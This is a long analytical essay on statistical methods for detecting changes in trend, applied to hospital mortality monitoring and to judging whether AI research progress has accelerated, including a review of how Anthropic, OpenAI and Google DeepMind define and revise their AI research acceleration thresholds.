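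The early months of a drift provide little evidence. In the first month, the pace is only a twelfth of a point above normal. Because evidence grows with the square of the difference, that month provides 1/144 as much evidence as a month after the full increase. Even a rule designed for this exact drift, which adds up the log-likelihood ratio each month, would not reach a noise-free total of 4 until month 16. The ordinary cumulative sum reaches it in month 17, so knowing the exact shape of the drift gains only one month in this example. The choice between a fixed and a rolling baseline matters more, because it determines whether the noise-free chart raises an alarm at all.

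Liang and colleagues extend the theory to changes that keep developing, such as the early phase of a pandemic wave. They prove that a version of the cumulative sum with a limited window is close to optimal when false alarms are rare and the user knows the path the data will follow after the change. They also give a version for paths with unknown parameters, such as the growth rate. The theory requires evidence to keep accumulating fast enough, which it does for a drift that settles at a new pace if the baseline is fixed. A rolling baseline catches up with the new pace, so the evidence stops growing and a lasting speed-up looks temporary. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that the usual optimality criteria may not suit temporary changes, because an alarm after the change has ended may be too late to be useful.

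### A detector built for gradual change

When the path of a drift is unknown, the statistical model can include gradual change itself. *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) describes a model that estimates when a drift starts and stops, and in between, the average can move at a steady rate. The program follows thousands of possible histories, discards those that predict new readings badly, and raises an alarm when enough of the surviving histories include a new change.

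Browne tested the model on simulated data whose average fell by four standard deviations over 100 steps. In 30 trials, the model detected the start of the drift after 22 or 23 steps on average, depending on the alarm threshold. Two methods that assume sudden changes took between 53 and 65 steps. Browne's model also detected the end of the drift, after another 30 to 36 steps, whereas the other two methods never did.

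The comparison overstates the new model's advantage because one of its competitors was designed for a sudden jump of the full four standard deviations, which poorly describes the early drift. An ordinary cumulative sum designed for a change of one standard deviation, with a limit of h = 5, would raise a false alarm about every 938 steps, and without noise it would pass the limit at step 28. Page's 1954 cumulative sum method, designed for a smaller change, therefore seems able to provide most of the improvement over that competitor.

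Browne's model also started with the correct initial average and noise level, and with a range for the drift rate that Browne intended to be within 10% of the true value. Wider ranges gave almost identical results, except for a longer delay. An AI lab has no earlier series of research accelerations on which to base such a range.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

Browne's other competitor was a widely known method from Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). It estimates the *run length*, the time since the last change. After 30 months of data, the program has a probability for each possible run length, such as 3 months, 10 months or all 30. For each run length, it predicts the next reading using only the readings since the supposed change. When the reading arrives, the run lengths that predicted it well become more probable. The program also allows for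 a new change at every step.

The result is more informative than a yes-or-no alarm. A lab could learn, for instance, that there was a 70% probability of a change within the past four months, and then decide what probability justified action. The calculation extends the one for Massey and Wu's red and blue balls to a case where the program has to learn the new source's properties from the data.

Its user must specify how often changes are likely. Adams and MacKay set the average gap between changes at 250 readings in two of their demonstrations and at 1,000 in the third. They also assume that changes are abrupt, that readings between changes come independently from one unchanging distribution, and that conditions after a change are unrelated to those before it. These assumptions suit one of their examples, measurements from a drill passing through layers of rock, but not a lab whose pace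 rises a little each month from the previous month's level.

Browne explains that when the change is slow, the method keeps learning and includes readings from the start of the drift in its estimate of normal behaviour. The old baseline gradually disappears, so later readings stand out less. A lab could avoid this by fixing the distribution for the old pace in advance, but it would then be using a different method.

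### E-detectors

The methods described so far need a fairly exact description of normal readings, such as a normal distribution with a known spread. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) replaces this with a much looser description. The user states only what kinds of behaviour count as "no change", for example that gains average no more than 1 point and always lie within certain bounds. The readings don't have to be independent or follow the same distribution.

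The method is easiest to understand as a series of bets. Each month, a new gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the pace has risen, at odds under which no gambler can expect to profit if nothing has changed. After 100 months without a change, the gamblers can expect to have at most 100 dollars between them. An *e-detector* is any running total M with this property:

expected M at the time of stopping ≤ expected time of stopping

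The inequality must hold for every rule for when to stop, and for every kind of behaviour that counts as no change. If the lab raises an alarm when M reaches 338, the inequality implies that the expected time until a false alarm is at least 338 months. This guarantee requires no assumption about what happens after the change, so it holds whether the lab is looking for a step or a drift.

Detection delay has no such universal guarantee. Shin and colleagues prove bounds on the delay for certain families of data, and generally assume that readings after the change are independent of those before it. The user also has to choose bets that would win after a plausible speed-up.

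The guarantee makes the detector slower. If the example lab used a cumulative-sum version with the same normal errors and set its threshold by this rule, h would rise from 4 to ln(338), or about 5.8, and the average delay after a jump to 2 would rise from 8 months to 12. In return, the lab would have a guaranteed minimum for the average time between false alarms instead of an approximation. Looser assumptions about the errors would generally add more delay.

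Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using the point difference in each game. They defined "no change" as the Cavaliers losing by at least one point on average, and their only other assumption was that no game would end with a margin above 80. They required false alarms to be at least 1,000 games apart on average. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. The example shows that the method can work on data that are hard to model, but the researchers already knew when the team had improved.

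In that example, the baseline for "no change" is a limit of minus one, which stays fixed as the team improves. If the user updated the limit every season, an e-detector could miss a slow improvement even while its guarantee about false alarms still held.

### Bristol and Shipman in hindsight

The best-known claims that a chart could have given an earlier warning concern two British medical scandals. In one, a high number of babies died after heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary. In the other, Harold Shipman, a family doctor, killed more than 200 of his mainly elderly patients between 1975 and 1998, and was finally arrested because of a badly forged will.

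Patients differ in how likely they are to die, so a chart of deaths has to adjust for risk. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the usual score for each patient. Let *p* be the patient's predicted chance of death, and suppose the chart looks for a rise in the odds of death by a factor of R:

score after a death = ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))

score after a survival = ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

With R = 2, if a patient had a 10% risk of dying, their death adds 0.60 to the sum and their survival subtracts 0.10. If the risk was 50%, death adds 0.29 and survival subtracts 0.41. A surgeon therefore doesn't trigger an alarm just by accepting difficult cases. An AI lab could make a similar adjustment by subtracting the gain it would expect from extra computing power alone.

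In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a close relative of this chart to old records of Bristol patients under the age of one from 1984 to 1995, and of Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. With alarm limits the researchers considered reasonable, the test could have raised an alarm at Bristol after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

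The twelve-year gap between those two dates is the most useful part of the result. An alarm in 1985 might have saved many lives, while one in 1997 would have come near the end of the murders. The statistical method was the same, so the gap came from the data and the standard of comparison.

Later accounts often leave out this uncertainty. For instance, *Comparing risk prediction methods using administrative or clinical data* changes "could" to "would have been identified as statistical outliers long before" conventional statistics provided proof.

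A fair test of an alarm would also count how often it goes off for other doctors, because anyone who tests it on a famous disaster already knows which doctor to examine and roughly when the trouble began. The 2003 analysis included a team of heart surgeons in London, who showed no significant deviation from the expected results, but one team is a small control group. A pilot study for the public inquiry into Shipman, described in a 2012 paper by Spiegelhalter and colleagues, found that many other family doctors would also have triggered alarms. The pilot adjusted only crudely for risk, and the high death rates turned out to have innocent causes, such as caring for elderly people in care homes.

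The same problem would affect anyone who chose a baseline and a threshold for AI research speed after seeing the acceleration. They could probably find settings that raised an early alarm, but those settings would be convincing only if they also raised no alarm in periods, or at companies, where the pace had not changed.

### Live alarms in English hospitals

England has run a system of this kind on current data since 2007, which is a better test than applying it to past data. According to the 2012 paper, the health regulator could monitor about 200,000 cumulative sums at a time, covering roughly 1,200 patient groups in 160 hospital trusts. Even very rare false alarms add up across so many charts, so the regulator used a strict threshold and got about 30 alerts a quarter. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, it pursued 42 with the hospitals after checking the data. A lab with far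 fewer charts would still need to allow for false alarms. If it monitored 20 independent measures, each with a false alarm every 338 months, it would have one about every 17 months.

It is hard to tell how much the alerts help. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the relative risk of death fell by 38% in the month after an alert and by 52% after six months. But about one in five alerts could have been due to chance alone, and results usually improve after an unlucky period whatever the hospital does. Likewise, if a few lucky months set off an AI lab's alarm, its pace could appear to slow afterwards, and the lab could wrongly credit a new policy.

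An alarm also doesn't reveal its cause. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* recommends checking the accuracy of the data first. This is sensible, but it gives an organisation an easy way to dismiss a warning. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in central England, triggered alerts for several kinds of patients from mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records. The regulator began an investigation in March 2008 and found a sustained excess of deaths and many failures in how the trust was run.

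## Finding a change of pace in a short record of model releases

An analyst looking back over a finished record, such as the release dates and scores of two dozen models, wants to know whether the slope changed, by how much, and when. But a leading lab releases only a handful of major models a year, so the analyst has very few points from which to estimate all three.

### Fitting a line with a bend

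The usual method is *piecewise linear regression*, which fits a line that may change slope at one date:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the time, b is the slope before the *breakpoint* τ, and b + c is the slope after it. A computer tries many values of τ, works out the best a, b and c for each, and keeps the combination with the smallest sum of squared distances between the scores and the line. The two pieces of the line meet at the breakpoint, but a looser version fits two separate lines, so the level can jump there as well.

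A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because c can be zero. The analyst therefore needs a rule for how much better the fit must be. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of squared distances, and k is the number of parameters. The model with the lower value is preferred. A bend adds two parameters, its size and its date, so the penalty rises by 2 ln(n). To offset that increase, the bend must reduce RSS by 23% with 24 scores, or by about 40% with 8.

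### What a year of releases can show

The precision of a slope depends on how far the scores scatter around the line and how widely the releases spread over time:

slope error = scatter / √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their mean)

Suppose a lab releases six models over one year, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 years, and their scores typically differ from the trend by 2 points. The squared distances of the release dates from their mean add up to 0.70, so the standard error of the slope is 2/√0.70, or about 2.4 points a year. If the lab's old pace was 15 points a year, a doubling to 30 is more than six standard errors above it, but a 1.2-fold rise to 18 is only 1.25 standard errors above it and could easily be luck.

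The error grows sharply as the window shrinks, because a shorter window has fewer releases and they span less time. The table uses the same release schedule and scatter.

| Window | Releases | Slope error (points a year) | Speed-up that stands two standard errors above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11 | 1.0 | 1.13 times |
| 1 year | 6 | 2.4 | 1.32 times |
| 7 months | 4 | 4.5 | 1.6 times |
| 5 months | 3 | 7.1 | 1.9 times |
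| 2.4 months | 2 | 14.1 | 2.9 times |

A true speed-up equal to the value in the last column would pass the two-error mark only half the time. The table's figures also apply only if the old pace is known. If the analyst estimates it from another year with six releases, the error of the difference between the two slopes rises from 2.4 points to 3.4.

More releases reduce the error much less than more time does. Twelve models in one year instead of six would reduce it from 2.4 to 1.8, while a second year at the old schedule would reduce it to 1.0. The lab in the example would need about a year and a half of releases after the change to detect a 1.2-fold rise at two standard errors.

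A small change is even harder to date. An analyst could estimate the date by fitting one line to the year before the change and another to the year after, then finding where they cross. The estimate would typically be off by about a month and a half if the pace doubled, and by about eight months if it rose 1.2-fold.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the study that linked faster progress to the first reasoning models. The study used four measures. The first was Epoch AI's own capabilities index, with results back to March 2022. The second was METR's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Epoch AI took its logarithm so that steady doubling would appear as a straight line. The third measure combined several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth came from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.

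For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves.

| Curve | Formula | How the pace behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Each group has its own level and slope |
| Piecewise line | Straight, or with one bend, as BIC decides | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
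| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as t approaches t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit the noise in past scores and then predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It used *expanding-window cross-validation*, which fits each curve to an early window of the record, measures its errors on later scores, extends the window by one score and repeats. For the capabilities index, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each window, but also checked shorter and longer periods.

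They prepared the data in four ways, in case the choice of models affected the answer. One version kept only models that set a record, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record-setters into daily series, one by carrying the best score forward and the other by drawing straight lines between records. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

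Progress sped up on three of the four measures instead of following a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their scores rose about two to three times as fast as other models' scores. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a straight line fitted it best.

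To check how secure the rankings were, the researchers removed one score at a time, or a tenth of a daily series, and counted how often a different curve ranked first. They call this an approximate technique, not a formal test. Several other accelerating curves also fit well on each of the three measures, so the researchers could not estimate a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence on whether it did so suddenly or gradually. The label "reasoning" is also imprecise, because within the same few months labs began both training more heavily with reinforcement learning and using more computing power per answer.

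Epoch AI gives two possible reasons for the WeirdML result. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not been training for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break harder to detect statistically. By the arithmetic above, one year can be enough to reveal a doubling, so the second reason is convincing only if WeirdML scores scatter widely or few early models were scored.

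The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Those tasks include much of AI research, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

### The slope ratio in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic began reporting a *slope ratio* in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company plots its models' scores on its internal index, AECI, against time. It uses only the best-scoring configuration of each model and leaves out models that did not set a new company record. It then picks a breakpoint, fits a line to the points on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

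Anthropic calculated slope ratios with a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got values between 1.86 and 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the card, gives the slopes. The last column follows from the order of the releases.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope | Ratio | Models in the later segment, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
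| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 2 |

The highest ratio depends on two models released about two months apart. If scores scatter by 2 points, the standard error of that later slope would be about 17 points a year, and a range of two standard errors either way would put the ratio anywhere from about 2 to 6.5. The release dates matter as much as the scores, because a gain of 10 points in two months is a pace of 60 points a year, while the same gain in three months is a pace of 40.

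Mythos Preview's own score was also uncertain, because Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model, which left few to measure it by. Anthropic was most concerned about its choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. Outsiders can't check the bend directly against Epoch AI's scores because the two indexes are not comparable.

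The company accepted that its trajectory had bent upward, but concluded that AI had not doubled its pace. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. These interviews were its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details were sensitive. The company had also followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution, and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed.

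Anthropic's other argument started from the roughly fourfold uplift that staff reported. It estimated that this sped up research overall by a factor of less than two, and that a doubling would take about ten times as much uplift. That implies an uplift of around 40, compared with nine in the toy model. Because the two conversions from uplift to overall speed differ so much, the estimate is a weak reason for confidence by itself, although the interviews don't depend on it.

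The slope ratio is also a lagging measure. The bend before Mythos Preview reflects the work done to build that model, and any AI help with that work came from earlier models. Any contribution Mythos Preview made to research could appear only in the scores of its successors.

Anthropic uses the measure mainly to rule out an AI-driven speedup, reasoning that if overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot be speeding it up. But AI could be making up for diminishing returns, which would leave the overall pace unchanged. In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that internal use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". A ​short record also makes small changes hard to detect, so failing to find a 1.2-fold rise in pace in a year of releases is almost no evidence against one.

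### One jump or a faster climb

A single strong model can produce a high slope ratio even if the lab goes straight back to its old pace. Suppose a lab gains 15 points a year, releases a model every two months, and one model scores an extra 6 points that later models keep. The analyst puts the breakpoint at the model before the jump.

| Months after the breakpoint | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
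| Slope ratio after a one-off jump of 6 points | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Slope ratio after a lasting doubling | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At four months the two histories look almost the same. It takes later releases to tell them apart, and random scatter would make that take longer. A method that fits separate levels as well as slopes, like Epoch AI's reasoning split, can represent a jump properly, but it has to estimate one more number from the same few points.

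An unusually large training run could plausibly cause such a jump. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. A lab that scales up this much at once brings forward gains it would otherwise have made later, and it can't keep growing at that rate. Todd also thinks the jump might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have been catching up. People who converted Mythos Preview's scores to Epoch AI's scale put it roughly on the public trend. Todd considers these explanations more likely than a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but doesn't rule it out.

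Anthropic returned to the question in later cards. In June, it put Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3 on the index, compared with 158.9 for the best Mythos Preview snapshot. Both were about equally far above the old trend. Anthropic reasoned that if gains were compounding, Mythos 5 would have been further above the trend than Mythos Preview was.

That one result could do little to show whether the lab was gaining 15 points a year or 30. The two models came out about two months apart, and in that time the slower pace would add 2.5 points and the faster pace 5. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 ran from 157.3 to 165.4, more than three times as wide as the 2.5-point difference between those predictions.

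In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, making it the first Opus model above the old trend. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had both been on the trend. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not read the score as a further change of slope. Although the score was nominally the highest yet, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as not having advanced the record and left it out of the ratio.

By September, with Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, Anthropic concluded that the Mythos Preview jump looked like a one-time event that had shifted the whole trend upward. The choice of breakpoint still affects that reading, because any single line that begins in October 2025 includes the jump in its slope. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on this index from that date, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

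The September card also shows how much past scores can change. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and tests. Between two cards, Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 to 159.5 and Opus 5 from 162.1 to 160.7. These changes are well within the published intervals, but each equals a month or more of progress at the old pace. An analyst should therefore take all scores from the same version of the index.

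### Bends that come from the record

Releasing models more often can make a lab seem to speed up when its rate of progress hasn't changed. Suppose a lab improves by 15 points a year and at first releases a model every six months. If an analyst carries each score forward until the next release, the plotted level is on average three months out of date, or 3.75 points too low. When the lab switches to monthly releases, the shortfall drops to about 0.6 points. The switch therefore adds about three points to the plotted line, although research is no faster. Epoch AI's interpolated series avoids this by joining one record to the next with a straight line.

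Benchmarks near their ceiling distort the record in a less predictable way. In the formula for Epoch AI's index, a rise from 50% to 52% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 corresponds to one index point, while a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to nearly seven. A few flawed questions or lucky answers near the ceiling can therefore look like months of progress. If the test has a hidden maximum below 100%, better models all get the same score and progress seems to stop. Adding harder benchmarks fixes these problems only if older models are tested on them too.

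The conditions of a test can also change without anyone noticing. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that earlier runs had used whatever type of processor was available, which affected the results. The speed-up rose by 16% from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in the published figures, but by 65% when the company reran both models on one fixed processor type. An analyst using the published figures would have missed most of the gain.

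Training a model for one kind of test raises its scores on that test faster than it raises the model's general ability. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic published the findings in its September card. The model was markedly better than its predecessors at a constrained contest in training a small language model quickly, but METR thought it plausible that the developers had trained it specifically for tasks like that. It was still below expert level on more open-ended research and reasoning tasks. An index made mostly of constrained tasks would rise more steeply than one made of open-ended tasks. A company can cause this without meaning to mislead anyone, since it naturally tests for the skills it is trying to improve.

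Analysts can also create a bend by choosing the breakpoint after looking at the scores. If nothing has changed, a breakpoint fixed in advance will show a rise of more than two standard errors about 2.3% of the time. Someone who tries ten dates and reports the largest rise would find one that big about 20% of the time if the ten results were independent. The results share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 2.3%. BIC only partly reduces this risk, because it counts the breakpoint as one parameter however many dates were searched. Epoch AI's reasoning split avoids the search by grouping models according to how they work, though anyone choosing that split in 2026 already knew roughly when progress had sped up.

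Reporting several breakpoints, as Anthropic did, at least shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of breakpoint. Anthropic also recalculated the index at each past release using only the data available at the time. If every new model had appeared to bend the trend when it was released, a bend at Mythos Preview would have meant very little.

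## The reference period written into lab safety thresholds

An analyst who picks a breakpoint after seeing the scores can easily find one that looks impressive. A lab can guard against this by choosing the comparison before the results come in, as some labs have tried to do in their safety policies. These policies list *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which a company plans stronger precautions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

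Such a threshold needs a reference period and a multiple that separates a worrying speed-up from an ordinary one. It also needs a rule for attributing the change to AI, since a lab can speed up by buying chips or hiring people. Finally, someone has to decide whether the threshold has been met.

### What the three policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a threshold that can be crossed in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

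OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two levels for self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, was equivalent to giving each of them a very good mid-career engineering assistant. It reached the "Critical" level if it was a better research scientist than any human, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI's example was the step from o1 to o3, shortened to four weeks.

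The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a level for models whose use had made AI progress substantially faster than "historical rates". It did not specify which dates those rates covered or how many times faster progress had to be.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI's Critical level, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | The fastest extended rate without significant AI help, and the rate expected now without it | 2024 | "Historical rates" |
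| Multiple | 2 | 5, for several months | "Substantially" faster |
| Attribution to AI | Plausible, for a substantial part of the change | The model causes the improvement | The speed-up results from using the model |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal governance bodies |

Only OpenAI named a year, which gave its threshold a fixed baseline that staff could not reinterpret as they got used to a faster pace. The threshold's weakness was that it required five times the baseline pace, sustained for several months. A lab that started at the baseline and doubled its pace every year would take about 2.3 years to reach that multiple. The invented lab, which doubled its pace and stayed there, would never cross the threshold.

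All three companies leave the decision to insiders, who are mostly continuous observers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports that discuss whether the company has crossed its thresholds. They then share the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company and can request an outside review. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreement but can't overrule the company.

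### Two comparison rates in one rule

Anthropic compares its pace with two rates. One is the fastest it has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the rate it would expect now without those contributions. Progress must be twice as fast as both, so the higher one sets the bar:

required pace = 2 × the larger of (fastest past pace without AI, pace expected now without AI)

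The table applies this rule to three invented cases. In each, the fastest past pace without AI is 1.0.

| What is happening | Pace expected now without AI | Actual pace | Required pace | Doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady pace | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Research gets harder and AI makes up the difference | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | No |
| Extra computing power accounts for half of the increase | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | No |

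Nobody can observe how fast a lab would progress without AI, so the lab has to estimate that pace. If its estimate is too high, its research has to go faster before it reaches the threshold.

To illustrate a doubling in the rate of progress, Anthropic starts with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, a lab would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress.

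### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would cross the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

By early 2026, the company was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the lower level. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because models had saturated most of its tests.

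Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. In it, the company described the acceleration it was concerned about as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers wondered whether this meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, the company specified in version 3.1 that it meant progress. The difference is large, since Anthropic's staff had claimed about a fourfold productivity uplift in March. If the true figure was even half that, researchers had already doubled their productivity.

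In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again to specify that it would not be met if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stayed level or slowed. By this version, the text no longer mentioned 2018–2024, and the reference period depended instead on when AI's contributions became significant.

### Whether the baseline moved

A critic could argue that the threshold itself has a rolling baseline. People who knew the latest results wrote each revision, and each time they ruled out a reading under which the company might already have crossed the threshold. The August risk report describes conditions as of 15 July, one week after the July version took effect.

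Anthropic described the April changes as "mostly clarificatory", and either of the later revisions may look like little more than clarification when compared only with the version before it. The change since the March 2025 policy is larger. Under that policy, if a model could fully automate entry-level research, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. The July 2026 policy has no entry-level threshold, although a separate threshold covers AI systems with enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage.

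Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it dropped a pledge to stop training such a model unless the company could be certain it was safe. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

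Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments.

Anthropic made the July revision because it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. If AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, the two effects could keep canceling out and progress might never accelerate out of control. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

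The April clarification is convincing because the earlier wording already referred to AI progress. There is also a good argument for dropping the dates. Epoch AI linked a faster trend to the first reasoning models, released in 2024. A comparison with the 2018–2024 average would count that speed-up towards the doubling even if automated research did not contribute to it.

Even so, the change made the threshold easier to reinterpret, because people can disagree for years about when AI's contributions became significant but not about when 2018 began. The July exclusion also removed a warning that a lab depended heavily on AI to maintain its pace. Anthropic publishes old versions of the policy and a list of changes, so outsiders can trace the revisions. It could answer most of the criticism by also continuing to report its results against the old definitions.

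### The November 2026 filings

Anthropic filed the first version of the prospectus for its planned public share sale on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. It added that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company now said it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the amendment also added an acknowledgement that Anthropic had previously failed to identify such an acceleration until after it had happened. This is direct evidence from a lab that its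 own people can miss a speed-up.

On 5 November, METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, argued that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. METR's estimate is close to the measure in the policy, but it compares recent progress with the general pace before October 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended pace before significant AI help. If progress was uneven before October 2025, the policy's bar would be higher.

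Anthropic wrote in its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) also tested the model and thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR had reached that view by 23 September, before it finished its wider study of Anthropic.

One day later, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Zinner, the company announced in the filing that it had crossed the threshold. It based this decision on its expectations for future models and its general pace of improvement, and explicitly not on the current models' results. It also removed the sentence saying that it had not designated any model. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

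These statements can all be true. On 2 November the company thought it might soon meet the definition, and by 10 November it had decided it did. The system card covered one model, while the final amendment covered the whole company's expected pace. A lab can expect its next few models to complete a doubling even if its latest model can't replace its researchers.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless objected to the system card's conclusion, which came soon after METR's report. The policy's wording supports part of the objection. The acceleration test applies to the pace across a series of models, so no single model can pass or fail on its own. Anyone who read only the system card would have learned that Mythos 5.2 fell short, but not that the company was about to decide that the threshold had been met.

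The difference between a model and a trend may also affect when outside review is required. The policy requires this review if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November Anthropic reached its conclusion without naming such a model, so it is unclear when the requirement would begin.

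### Observed or expected

Letting reviewers decide based on the progress they expect can greatly reduce detection delay, because a reviewer who insists on seeing a year of doubled progress has to wait for the year to end.

At the invented lab, the pace rose from 1.0 in the last quarter of year 1 to 1.2 and then 1.4 in the next two quarters. A forecaster who extended that line in June of year 2 would expect the pace to reach 2.0 at the start of year 3. A reviewer waiting for a full year at the doubled pace would not decide until the end of year 3, 18 months after the forecaster.

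With only the capability scores, the forecaster would have weak evidence for the earlier decision. When each month's measured gain is typically off by half a point, a quarterly average is off by about 0.3, so a rise from 1.2 to 1.4 could easily be chance. The forecaster would also need evidence such as labour uplift or early results from unreleased models. If the pace had stopped rising at 1.4, the forecast would have caused a false alarm.

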